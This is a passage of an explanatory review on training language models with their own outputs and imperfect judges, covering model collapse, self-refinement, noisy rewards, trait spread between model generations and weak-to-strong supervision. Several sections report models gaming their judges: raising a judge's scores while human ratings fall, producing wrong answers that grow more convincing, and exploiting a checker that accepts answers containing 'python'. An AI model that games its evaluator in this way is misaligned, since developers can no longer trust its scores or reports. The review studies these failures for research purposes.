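The most effective remedy was to let the model reason before each answer. For Qwen3 models trained to do this, accuracy at turn 100 didn't fall even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and reinforcement learning may also have made them less likely to continue patterns they see. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped too, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on older information.

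Asking the model to check its own work was less reliable. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks soon filled their context window. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Keeping a running total is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also examined published records of agents failing at more realistic ones. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a set of simulated household tasks. These estimates come from written descriptions of the failures and can't show that earlier errors caused later ones.

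Two later papers found similar problems in other settings. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a tool call that has just failed. Rewording the error message made almost no difference, but copying the failed call into it made the models about twice as likely to repeat the call. Each further failure added another copy to the context and raised the likelihood again. This suggests that the models respond partly to the presence of the call's text, regardless of how the error message describes it.

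*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) looked at real conversations between people and chatbots. In one, a user asked for code using one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. A classifier model found this kind of carry-over in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses (14.3%) and in 39% of conversations.

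When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, every retested case disappeared, so length alone wasn't the cause. This is limited evidence, though, because the unrelated text contained no mistake for the model to carry over. A test with arithmetic problems revealed in stages gives stronger support, since removing the model's past answers restored some of its lost accuracy. A likely reason, given in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), is that an early misreading of the task keeps steering later answers even after the user has supplied enough information to correct it.

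Shortening contexts can be very harmful, as the AppWorld case shows, although these results seem to favor it. In ordinary conversations, Huang and colleagues found that replacing each past answer with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full text. But 36% of the users' later requests didn't depend on anything earlier, so there was often little to lose, whereas the AppWorld notes held methods that the agent needed again. Huang and colleagues also summarized each original answer separately, so a poor summary couldn't corrupt the others. A sensible rule is to discard old attempts freely but protect facts and methods that would be hard to rediscover.

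### Scores that rise during self-refinement

In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, a judge scores and criticises it, and the model revises the answer with that criticism in its context. Often the same model is both writer and judge. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having models repeatedly edit essays. The judge's scores rose, while human ratings levelled off or fell. The size of this gap depended on the model and on how much of the conversation the writer and the judge shared.

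Reward hacking can happen without any training. The feedback in the context is enough for the model to find what the judge scores highly, and each round of revision gives it another chance. Developers who use the final score to select training examples are therefore selecting partly for the model's ability to raise that judge's scores. They would do better to score the first and last drafts with a check that wasn't used in the revisions.

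### From context to training data

Problems in a context can become permanent when developers train on the resulting rollouts. Suppose an agent makes three failed calls and succeeds on the fourth. GRPO with a single outcome reward gives equal credit to everything the agent wrote in that rollout, so training makes the failed calls more likely along with the successful one. The hints in *G-Zero* are designed to influence the model's weights, so a misleading hint could do lasting harm in the same way.

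*Qwen-AgentWorld* warns that reinforcement learning "amplifies data artifacts through on-policy rollouts", meaning that flaws in the data grow as the model trains on its own output. The recorded sessions contained many cycles in which an agent produced garbage, received an error and tried again. The team skipped the bad exchanges but carried the computer's current state forward to the next valid turn, because later turns depend on that state. It also removed turns in which an action had no visible effect, since these would teach the model to predict that nothing changes.

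Another option is to keep a turn in the context but exclude it from the training loss, so that the model can use it as input without being trained to produce it. The Qwen team did this at an earlier stage of training for most turns that merely echoed their input. Doing the same with an agent's failed calls would let the model learn to recover from mistakes without training it to make them. Deleting every mistake would leave it with no examples of recovery.

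## What happens when the outputs are reused as training text?

Developers also train new models on text that earlier models wrote. Some do this deliberately by fine-tuning on selected answers, and others do it accidentally by collecting web pages that contain machine-written text. A habit or an error can then pass to the next model even if nothing in that model's training rewards it. Training on model-written text can also lose information, with or without a judge.

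### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a model solves the shop question by an unusual but valid method in one answer out of 1,000, and developers train its successor on 1,000 of its answers. The chance that none of those answers uses the method is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

If the method is missing from the sample, a successor that copies the sample exactly will never use it, and neither will any model trained on that successor's answers. If the method appears two or three times, the successor uses it more often, so it is less likely to disappear in the next round. But once it is absent it can't return, so losses accumulate. The chance that it has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

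Common methods are much safer, so the loss of rare ones is hard to notice with a general measure of variety. A method that appears in 1% of answers has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being missed in the first round. In the same example, the chance that two random answers use different methods falls by an average of only 0.1% per round, even as rare methods disappear.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of this argument in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early model collapse, in which rare cases disappear, from late collapse, in which the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They proved that if each generation exactly copies a sample of fixed size, the chain eventually produces only one output from then on. Real models also make other errors, because a network may be unable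 to represent the true pattern or training may fail to find the best fit. The model then writes things the original data would never have contained, and the next model is trained on them as if they were genuine.

The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a set of Wikipedia articles. Each generation of the model was given every 64-token block of the articles and predicted the next 64 tokens, and those predictions became the next generation's training text. The researchers then measured each generation's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, on real articles. Fine-tuning on the real text had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on none of the original text, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. By the ninth generation, the continuation of a passage about church architecture had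 become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

The models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, so rare wording probably disappeared faster than it would have under ordinary random sampling.

### Keeping the original data

In the harsher of those experiments, each generation's text replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers more often add new text to their existing data. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new collection replaced the old one, later models got progressively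 worse at predicting held-out stories. When the researchers instead added it to everything collected so far, later models did as well as the first or better. The larger quantity of text doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers replaced the old text with purely synthetic text equal in size to the accumulated collection, models still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference using linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data that the previous model generated. Every round adds some random error. If new data replace old data, each round adds the full amount, and after n rounds the total is

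1 + 1 + 1 + … = n

If the data accumulate, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the pool. Their noise moves the fit by about 1/i as much, and the squared error they add is 1/i² as large:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < 1.65

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's if new data replaces the old each round, and about 1.6 times if the data accumulates. With ever larger datasets that are purely synthetic, the multiple is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is about 5.2 after 100 rounds and grows without limit.

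Rare cases can still be lost even when the average error is bounded. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating the data greatly slowed the decline, but the generated faces stopped showing details such as glasses. It also isn't clear how little real data would be enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) interprets the evidence as showing that small, fixed shares of human data don't stop collapse, although a 10% share prevented most of the damage in Shumailov and colleagues' short chain. The safest policy these results support is to keep all the original data, because data generated later can't replace rare cases that have been lost.

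### What filtering changes

Developers usually train only on the model outputs that pass a check by a program, a person or another model. In research on model collapse, whatever does the checking is called a verifier.

Even a mediocre verifier can help in a single round. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained models on arithmetic problems that another model had answered. Without verification, a model trained on 10 million such examples did worse than the first model, which had learned from one-fiftieth as many. The paper rates verifiers on a scale from 0.5, for choosing at random, to 1, for a perfect check. With the full 10 million examples, the new model overtook the first when the verifier's rating was about 0.6.

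Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens when the filtering continues for many rounds. They also used linear regression. Their verifier accepts a generated data point if it lies close enough to what the verifier's own estimate, θ_c, would predict. They call θ_c the verifier's "knowledge center". If θ_k is the model's estimate after k rounds, they proved that, for a suitable training procedure,

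E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + noise

Here E means the average over random samples, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term therefore shrinks every round, and the noise disappears if the number of verified examples keeps growing. The true value doesn't appear in the formula, so in the long run the model approaches whatever value the verifier's check is centred on, even if that value is wrong.

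Suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 9.5 and the verifier's estimate is 11. If each round halves the distance to 11, the model's next three estimates are 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round, so a developer who evaluated the method at that point would recommend it. But the error then rises to 0.63 and 0.81 in the next two rounds and approaches 1, twice its starting value. A stricter verifier would only move the estimates to 11 faster.

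Filtering helps at first because it discards large errors, which makes the estimate less noisy, but it hurts later because each round adds the verifier's bias to the model. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found a similar rise and fall when a reward model filtered the training data and the number of examples per round stayed constant. Increasing the number each round made training more stable, though very long training still sometimes caused a decline.

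Yi and colleagues' experiments with neural networks mostly show the early gains. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. The verifier had learned from 60,000 real digits. On a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the generator scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000. Retraining without filtering made the images much worse, and with weak verifiers, quality stopped improving early or declined.

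These results qualify the claim in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. A good verifier can prevent collapse by bringing in information from outside the loop. In RLAIF, the judge often acts as the verifier by choosing which answers go into the next training set. However, the theorem assumes a fixed verifier, so it doesn't cover a model that judges itself.

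### Confidence changes more than knowledge

A common explanation of collapse is that a model grows more overconfident with each round of training on its own outputs, until it loses what it knew. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured confidence and knowledge separately. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers without checking whether they were right. They repeated this for five rounds and tested each version on 600 multiple-choice questions.

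Accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. The probability that the model was more confident in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one fell from 71.1% to 70.4%, which is within the noise. But the model's confidence increased. The original model was already badly overconfident, so the researchers first rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy. With the same rescaling, the model was 4.9 points too confident after five rounds. Accuracy also fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident.

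Majority-vote rewards concentrate a model's answers by design, but plain training on its own outputs need not do so. If p(y) is the model's probability of writing answer y, and the training data are exact samples from the model, the average update is proportional to

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

When a model trains once on answers sampled from its own full distribution, the average update is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Sumit and colleagues' standard method differed from this in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer. It also used top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens. This left only one possible token at 73% of steps at the start and at 90% after five rounds.

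The entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out its token probabilities are, fell by 60% over four rounds. Training on each answer only once prevented most of this decline. When the researchers also turned off top-p sampling, entropy stayed flat, though they tested this combination in only one run.

The result weakens the common explanation. Becoming more confident didn't make the model lose much knowledge, at least over five rounds, and much of the extra confidence came from avoidable choices in training. But the result doesn't refute the argument about rare cases. In the earlier example, the expected share of the unusual method also stays the same each round, because the times it becomes more common balance the times it disappears. Rare methods can therefore keep disappearing even when the average change is zero, and a multiple-choice test would probably not detect the loss.

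Remedies for collapse can also make a model's confidence less accurate. Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers left it 19 points underconfident, while keeping only its most confident answers made overconfidence worse in a single run. Most of these shifts were easy to correct. After each round, the researchers rescaled the model's confidence so that its average uncertainty matched that of the calibrated original. This required no correct answers and worked nearly as well as rescaling with them.

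### Training on junk text

The quality of training text matters whoever wrote it. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained four models on public posts from Twitter/X. In their main comparison, the junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 ordinary instructions so that it would still answer questions.

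The table shows the scores of Llama 3 8B. The first column is for the same model with the instruction training but no posts.

| Test | No posts | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Long-context tasks, overall | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Tracking variables in a long context | 98.3 | 86.3 | 22.4 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

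The harm to reasoning grew with the share of junk. With half junk and half control posts, the model scored 69.3 on the science questions. In most of its failures, the model skipped thinking. After training on junk alone, it answered without any reasoning in 84% of the failures. Short posts could teach a model to write short answers, but length wasn't the only cause. Junk selected only by popularity lowered the science score by 16.6 points relative to the control, compared with 10.0 points for junk selected only by length.

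Junk did less damage under a second definition, which covered posts that GPT-4o-mini rated as superficial or attention-seeking. The science score was 67.7 with junk alone and 77.6 when a fifth of the posts were good quality, slightly above the score with no posts.

Later training repaired only part of the harm. The researchers tried up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and also tried more training on ordinary web text. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points behind the original on the science questions, having regained only about 3 of the 20 lost points shown in the table. They were 9 points behind on long contexts, having regained about 14 of 23, and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. Asking the damaged model to criticise its own answers increased its errors, but criticism from GPT-4o-mini brought its rate of skipped thinking back to about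 normal.

The experiment shows that poor text can do lasting harm, but it didn't test self-training, because the junk was social media posts. Slop tends to be fluent and is often long, so it might cause different problems. The repairs were also small compared with a commercial model's training, and a larger effort might have worked.

### OpenAI's goblins

Deployed models have also passed on a habit through reused outputs. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins and other creatures in metaphors.

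After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its conversations for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include the word in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its average response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

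The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with the creature words higher, which nobody had intended. OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model gave the reward, but an AI judge that favoured whimsical metaphors would have had the same effect.

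The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made the words more common in rollouts, some rollouts became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model then used the words more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

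OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex telling it to avoid mentioning them.

The models mentioned goblins because a flawed reward had favoured it in training. They had not lost the ability to do their work. The evidence for the reward's role is good, since OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks. The evidence that reused rollouts carried the habit into GPT-5.5 is weaker, because OpenAI found the examples in the data but doesn't report training a version without them.

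### Do traits grow from one model to the next?

A fondness for goblins is harmless, but a model's values might spread in the same way. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait grows when each model trains on its predecessor's outputs. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a tendency to give harmful advice. They had GPT-4o-mini score the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification.

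When each round fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the latest outputs, traits usually held steady or faded. Some traits grew, but small changes to the setup could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that started from 24 examples of the trait, but adding two more examples made it fade almost to nothing. When the researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same first model, with different random seeds, the trait didn't grow in any of them. In the same test, sycophancy grew in five of ten runs. With free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. In these settings, a growing trait usually came with incoherent writing, and one model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

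Preference training produced more worrying results. The researchers used DPO, always preferring the latest model's answers to the original model's, and continued training the same model each round. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. The writing often remained fairly coherent, although sentences became much shorter. Restarting from the original model each round prevented these traits from growing in almost every configuration.

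A plausible reason for the difference is that imitation copies a trait imperfectly, while this kind of preference training repeatedly pushes the model away from where it started. Self-rewarding training also continues from the previous round's model, so a judge that scores flattery slightly higher could make each version more flattering than the last. However, Roe and colleagues built the preference for the newest answers into their experiment, and a real judge would not always push in one direction. The goblins don't contradict the results on imitation, because they spread while a reward still favoured them.

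Existing social biases can grow even without preference training. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on short biographies, then on biographies it had completed itself. They scored how unequally it recognised men's and women's occupations. Over five rounds of continued training, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 32.1%. Over the same rounds, the model got better at predicting its own training text, so a developer watching only that measure would have seen steady improvement. When each round restarted from an earlier model, the bias score rose only to 17.9 and MMLU accuracy fell only to 39.1%. When the model instead wrote biographies from a few examples, the bias score rose to 18.8 but then fell back to 13.5, while MMLU accuracy dropped even further.

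Removing every mention of a trait from training data may not stop a model from picking it up. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs made of digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the model trained to prefer owls mentioned them every time. The next generation did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 answers.

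A model could also have the preference without showing it in its answers. When the researchers removed the default system prompt used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the preference. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model, still without the system prompt, made the original model mention owls in 18.9% of answers.

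The researchers tested only one harmless trait, using copies of a single base model and three chains, two of which they chose because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers. Still, the results suggest that a word filter like the one OpenAI used for goblins could miss a trait that passes between closely related models, and that a test under unfamiliar instructions could wrongly suggest the trait had gone.

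## Can a model learn from a judge that is often wrong?

Models have improved under judges no better than themselves, and some have improved even when their rewards were random. Because training can amplify a judge's errors, stopping wherever the judge is often wrong would be the cautious choice, but it would give up real gains.

### Judges no larger than the policy

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained an extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that learned from an AI judge's choices between pairs of summaries. A much larger PaLM 2 judge agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of pairs, while a judge the same size as the model being trained agreed on only 62.7%. Yet when people compared summaries from before and after reinforcement learning, they preferred the later ones 71% of the time with the large judge and 68% with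 the small one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model that training started from, and it scored each answer directly. People preferred the trained model's answers 66% of the time.

A judge that is often wrong can still be useful because the reward model learns from thousands of its verdicts. Suppose 101 pairs all differ in the same way: one summary covers the main point and the other doesn't. If the judge is right 62.7% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that most of its verdicts favour the better summary is above 99%. But averaging doesn't remove an error the judge keeps repeating. Small PaLM 2 judges, for example, tended to choose by position, so Lee and colleagues had to show them every pair in both orders.

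People can usually tell a good summary from a bad one by reading it. The experiment is good evidence that a mediocre judge can help on tasks like this, but it doesn't test arguments with one subtle flaw.

### Why scattered errors cancel

Wilson and colleagues explain why wrong labels can do so little harm. Each update combines the effects of many questions, so the harm depends on whether the errors push the weights in the same direction.

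Suppose 20 labels in a batch of 100 are wrong. Each right label moves the weights one unit towards better reasoning, and each wrong label moves them one unit away, for a net gain of 60 units. Each wrong label also pushes the weights 5 units sideways, towards the mistake it rewards. If the mistakes are unrelated, the sideways pushes partly offset each other and total about 5 × √20 ≈ 22 units. If every wrong label rewards the same mistake, such as treating a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall as no change, the pushes add up to 5 × 20 = 100 units.

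| Questions | Wrong labels | Useful push | Sideways push, scattered errors | Sideways push, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 60 | 22 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 224 | 10,000 |

The cosine between an update and the useful direction measures how well they align, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. Going from the small batch to the large one raises the cosine from 0.94 to 0.999 when the errors are scattered, but it stays at 0.51 when the error is shared.

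Wilson and colleagues measured how wrong rewards change the training update on real models. They computed the gradient for each of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers, then calculated the update that different rewards would produce from those answers. When they flipped about 20% of the correct rewards at random, the estimated cosine similarity with the update from the correct rewards stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they flipped about 31% by that rule, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have moved the model away from right answers.

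For majority-vote rewards, the cosine was 0.997. Voting errors were mostly specific to one question, and at practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch of a run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the whole update still raised the model's chance of answering correctly on 82% of them.

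A wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose two of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer and the other six each give a different wrong answer. A vote makes the shared answer the label, which wrongly rewards the two rollouts but correctly rejects the other six. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a run in which, at the start, only 37% of the majority labels but 92% of the rewards were correct.

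Cancellation helps explain why majority voting works early on, but it doesn't rule out the later collapse. Even in the runs of about 20 steps, training on true labels finished ahead of majority voting. The errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, and the runs by He and colleagues lasted hundreds of steps.

### Errors that the policy can find

When a judge's errors are random, the useful part of its signal is proportional to

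J = (true-positive rate) − (false-positive rate)

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that noise in the rewards slows learning when J is above 0, stops it at 0 and makes the model worse below 0. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 test with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with no reversals. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

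Zhou's judge began with a J of 0.31, so if its errors had been random, the policy should still have learned, though slowly. Instead, J fell to 0.06 as the policy's wrong answers became more convincing. A value of J therefore applies only to the answers used to measure it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested consistent errors by making a checker misjudge every answer with a particular property. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% accuracy on arithmetic tasks with a clean reward, but only 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". When the checker accepted answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

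A judge whose weights change during training can also turn random errors into persistent ones, as in Zhu and colleagues' self-rewarding experiments.

### When almost every label is wrong

A study by He and colleagues tested an extreme case. They sampled 64 answers to each problem in DAPO-17k and chose 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of the votes. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the majority votes for these problems. In a few early steps, one or two majority votes matched the true answer, and after step 100 none did. The model still improved on two mathematics competitions outside the training data and didn't collapse.

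They also trained the model separately on each of six problems for which its most confident answer was usually wrong. In every case, it began to answer two other problems correctly. But these were the two problems it had also learned to solve when it trained on them directly, so it probably already leaned towards the right answers.

Cancellation can't explain the 32-problem result, because there were almost no right labels to outweigh the wrong ones. The model may instead have learned something that popular answers share whether or not they are right, such as finishing the argument and stating a clear result.

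*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. Zhu and Kang re-examined a dataset that Shao and colleagues used in 2025 to argue that models learn well from entirely wrong labels. With help from GPT-5 Pro, they found that at least 16% of the "wrong" labels were right, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checker missed an equivalent form. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with clean labels, and no better than when training rewarded any answer that appeared in a box.

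The damage grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over several tests. Zhu and Kang corrected human mistakes in 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and models trained on the uncorrected version were 5–12% less accurate. The result from He and colleagues therefore shows that wrong labels on a small set of problems can be harmless, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned mathematics from those labels.

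### Rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

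One explanation involves clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, often to about 20% up or down. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally often, so this asymmetry can leave a slight bias towards what the model already tends to write. Qwen's mathematics models often reason by writing code, which suits these problems.

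Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards produced no meaningful gain on newly generated ten-step calculations, and argues that the training had triggered the model to recall memorised answers.

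A third explanation is that stronger models can benefit from random rewards regardless of model family, and that the clipping bias is too small to provide a signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's answers are.

The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so the dispute remains open. Under any of these explanations, the model already had the ability or the answers, so a gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a judge supplied useful information.

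### Strong students with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The students could outperform their teachers. Researchers measure the effect as the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (student trained on true labels − teacher)

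If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the same student trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

A student can outperform its teacher because it doesn't copy every error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analysed students that learn by fitting a linear function. In the simplest case,

student's error = error with clean labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can reproduce

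In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Judging teachers by accuracy alone would miss this difference. Li and Cai also constructed two situations with identical questions and identical teachers' answers, in which the same teacher helps the student in one and harms it in the other. Telling the situations apart requires some knowledge of the true answers, although a few clean labels may be enough. The proofs don't cover the fine-tuning of a whole language model.

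Weak supervision can also fail when the data changes between training and testing. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that strong models then often ended up worse than their weak teachers. The researchers' remedy is to use several teachers and learn how much weight to give each. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses a model's internal activations to decide which weak labels to trust.

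In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to teach a 4-billion-parameter one to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days and recovered 97%. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, searched the strong model's activations for a consistent sign of which answer was better and gave more weight to examples where that sign agreed with the teacher's label.

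The agents couldn't see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scorer that used those labels. Outside information therefore helped them choose the method, even though it wasn't used to label the training data. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

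### Drawing out ability or adding it

These gains may come from ability that the model already has or from new ability that it gains in training. Burns and colleagues favoured the first explanation for weak-to-strong training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports their suggestion that fine-tuning makes concepts learned in pretraining more "salient". One of the automated researchers' methods fits this explanation. It relied on the strong model's untrained predictions and failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

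The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. If training raises the success rate per attempt from 1% to 60%, a single-attempt test shows a large improvement, but pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. If the original and trained models' pass@k curves meet when k, the number of attempts, is large, this suggests that training made existing successes more frequent. If the original model almost never succeeds, even with many attempts, and the trained model does, the trained model has probably learned something new.

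Reinforcement learning experiments differ on whether a trained model keeps its advantage over the original when both get more attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that training made facts easier to recall, but the advantage over the original model narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), however, started with a model that solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 attempts, and staged training brought it to 100%. For agents that use tools, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained model's lead grew with more attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead across several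 algorithms and models.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. Reinforcement learning taught the model to combine skills in new ways if it had already learned the component skills. If it had only memorised examples of the combined task, the model from before reinforcement learning could match the trained one when allowed up to 32 attempts.

Training can therefore give a model new abilities, but these results don't show that an unreliable judge is enough to do it. Zhu and Kang's comparison is more relevant because only the labels differed. With clean labels, the trained model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts they tested. With wrong labels, it was ahead only when each model had one attempt per problem, and with more attempts it fell up to 6.1% behind.

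Majority voting gave a similar result in Wilson and colleagues' runs. On MATH-500, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training on true labels. When the final answer was chosen by a vote among 64 answers, the gains were only 2.6 points with majority-vote training and 9.9 with true labels. According to He and colleagues, training on votes does add ability, because their trained model beat the original model's majority vote on AIME 2024. But the original model may already have reached the right answers, just not often enough to win the vote.

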